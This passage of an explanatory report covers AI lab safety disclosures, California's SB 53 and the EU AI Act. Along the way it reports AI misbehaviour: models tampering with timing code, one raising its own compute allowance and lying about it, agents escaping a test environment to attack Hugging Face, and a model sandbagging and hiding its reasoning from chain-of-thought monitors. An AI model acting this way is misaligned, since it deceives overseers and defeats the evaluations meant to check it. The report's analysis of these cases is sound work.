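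This was a better defence than the one in April, because Heidecke gave reasons why the risk might be lower. By then OpenAI had also reported, in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. If o3 was below the threshold, a less capable model probably was too. But this argument applies only to dangerous capabilities. A less capable model can be easier to trick, so o3's results are little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 resists misuse.

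OpenAI published its first safety results for GPT-4.1 that day, 30 days after the launch, on a new web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat listed the model's scores, where higher is better on every test, and eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025) gave the range across all the models shown.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.1 | All models on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
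| Standard refusals | Refusing requests for banned content | 0.99 | 0.99 for most |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks collected from red-teaming | 0.96 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| StrongReject | Resisting the most effective known attacks | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| System versus user | Obeying the system prompt when a user contradicts it | 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy on short factual questions | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.59 |
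| PersonQA | Accuracy on facts about people | 0.63 | 0.17 to 0.70 |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest StrongReject score on the hub, below even the small GPT-4o mini. The score makes it look weaker than it is, because OpenAI tested each model against only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt. GPT-4.1's score on human jailbreaks suggests it would do much better in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI scored every model on the hub the same way, and developers choosing between them in April would have wanted to know the result.

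The hub covered only text, although GPT-4.1 also accepts images. It included no dangerous-capability results and no explanation of why OpenAI had judged the model fit to release. It also had nothing from outside testers, whose findings took up several pages of the o3 card. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had found o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that one of the models covered by that card raised its own computing allowance from 100 to 500 credits and then lied about it.

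OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) described its results as a "snapshot" and told readers to consider them alongside the company's system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that OpenAI ran the tests itself and chose which results to show.

OpenAI could have filled most of these gaps with an addendum for GPT-4.1 instead of a full system card. It had already added one to GPT-4o's card to cover image generation. It now publishes addenda even for updates to existing models. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one for the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna.

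## From voluntary promises to legal duties, September 2025 to December 2026

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had backed the bill, and OpenAI had opposed it. Unlike the voluntary promises, the law sets a deadline for safety reports and a numerical test for which models need one.

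SB 53 is a milder law than its author, state senator Scott Wiener, first wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and set up a group of experts to propose an alternative. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made confidential companies' risk assessments of the models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the result as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

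### What SB 53 requires

The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

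| Document | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
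| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

A company can put the first two in a system card or model card, so the law did not create a new kind of document. The law limits what the document must cover by defining a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Bias,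 ordinary fraud and bad advice fall outside the definition.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers also have to follow their own frameworks and must not make materially false statements about doing so. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

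### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 under SB 53

SB 53 was still a bill when Google and OpenAI released these models in spring 2025. Had it been in force, both companies would have counted as large developers if their models crossed the threshold. Neither has disclosed how much computing power it used for training, so outsiders cannot say for certain whether either model would have needed a report.

Under SB 53, Google would have had to publish its report on 25 March, 22 days before it published the first card, if Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law counts a model as deployed when a company makes it available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the release. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Google could have invoked that exemption because it called the release experimental and wanted feedback. But it is hard to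 see evaluation as the main purpose of a product that Google sold to subscribers and, within days, opened to all its free users. The same definition would have covered Deep Research on the day OpenAI gave it to Pro subscribers, if the underlying model was large enough.

The April card would probably have fallen short of SB 53 even if Google had published it on launch day. It gave no dangerous-capability results and did not mention outside testers, and the law requires summaries of both. Google might have been able to get around the first requirement by explaining that it was relying on its results for Gemini 2.0, because the law lets companies decide in their frameworks how they assess a model.

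SB 53 would not have required everything critics wanted. Google could still have withheld how often hidden instructions in an email tricked the model into leaking private data. It might even have been able to argue that it did not have to disclose its most important omission, that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google's threshold concerns help to human attackers, while SB 53's definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

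SB 53 would have removed OpenAI's main excuse for GPT-4.1, because a model's rank against o3 or a rival's product has no bearing on whether it is a frontier model under the act. If GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, OpenAI would have owed a report on 14 April, even though the model was available only through the API, because deployment includes letting others combine a model with their own software. GPT-4.1 mini and nano would each have needed their own calculation. OpenAI would have owed nothing for a model below the threshold, however capable it was. California's legislators saw this gap and wrote in the act that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

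A numerical threshold is clearer than "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", but only the developer knows a model's actual number. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than California's law does, but makes less information public. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the strictest apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation that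 the EU's AI Office can request. They must publish a summary of the training data, but not the safety results.

Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, and this code comes closer to requiring a system card. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model by the time they put the model on the market. They have to publish a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

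Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

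### Alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, claiming that OpenAI had broken it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had published a safety report with the model, so the dispute was over whether the company had followed its own framework.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against dangers such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it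 had no definitive test for this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. That would have been easy, since SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The second accusation, in September, was about the contents of the safety reports. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project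 alleged at least three violations during the year.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It explained that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work, and that the new document showed how this work met particular legal requirements. That is a partial answer on cyberattacks, for which the Astra card gives a rating under the older framework, but a poor one on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. The Astra card discusses at length whether the model misbehaves or evades monitoring, but a reader cannot compare that discussion with a tier. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and of their results. OpenAI seems either to have assigned tiers and left them out, or to have departed from the framework by not assigning any.

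California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests models. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not comply with its own internal policies. The office also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the press the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

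The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law's definition, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm generally counts only if it is catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

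Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can sue under other laws. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over such incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Coverage of these disputes does not mention any company having to pay a penalty under SB 53.

### How labs document their models now

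The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent comparison. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using model cards, research papers and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points.

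| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade is more useful than the information sharing grade for judging safety reports, because it covers the tests companies ran, including those by outsiders. Information sharing also includes lobbying and participation in voluntary schemes, so a good grade there does not mean a company's reports are complete or on time. The panel gave OpenAI the best marks for risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade. It found "gaping holes" in xAI's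 evaluations, such as the lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measured disclosure more directly.

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development as their models approached dangerous thresholds. These changes matter more now that frameworks are legally binding. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but lets it adopt a looser one, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

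OpenAI's reporting has improved since GPT-4.1, at least for its most powerful models. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The company later added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A change log at the top of the card lists each revision, such as corrected scores on a health benchmark. A similar log would have made Google's revisions to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card easier to follow.

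### When a model suspects a test

Even a complete report published on launch day relies on the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. That assumption is less safe if the model can detect when someone is testing it.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of the situations that tempt it, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten test scenarios, the lab will measure a failure rate of 1%. If it suspects nothing in ordinary use, the failure rate there will be 10%, so the lab could report its figure honestly and still understate that rate by a factor of ten. Dangerous-capability results can also be too low if a model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

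OpenAI looks for this problem in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI counts how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and how often it then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. This method can detect only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being detected.

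These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra does so on its own. But they make a chain of thought with no signs of misbehaviour weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits and cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

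More realistic tests help because a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. That is reassuring if the monitors work equally well on both models, which is uncertain because Astra can sometimes evade them.

The best evidence of how a model behaves may come after release. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers have it use tools, but a report published at launch cannot include what the company learns from this monitoring. SB 53 requires a new public report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. If monitoring uncovers a critical safety incident, the developer must tell the state, but the incident report is exempt from public records requests. The public will get an anonymised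 summary each year, beginning in 2027.
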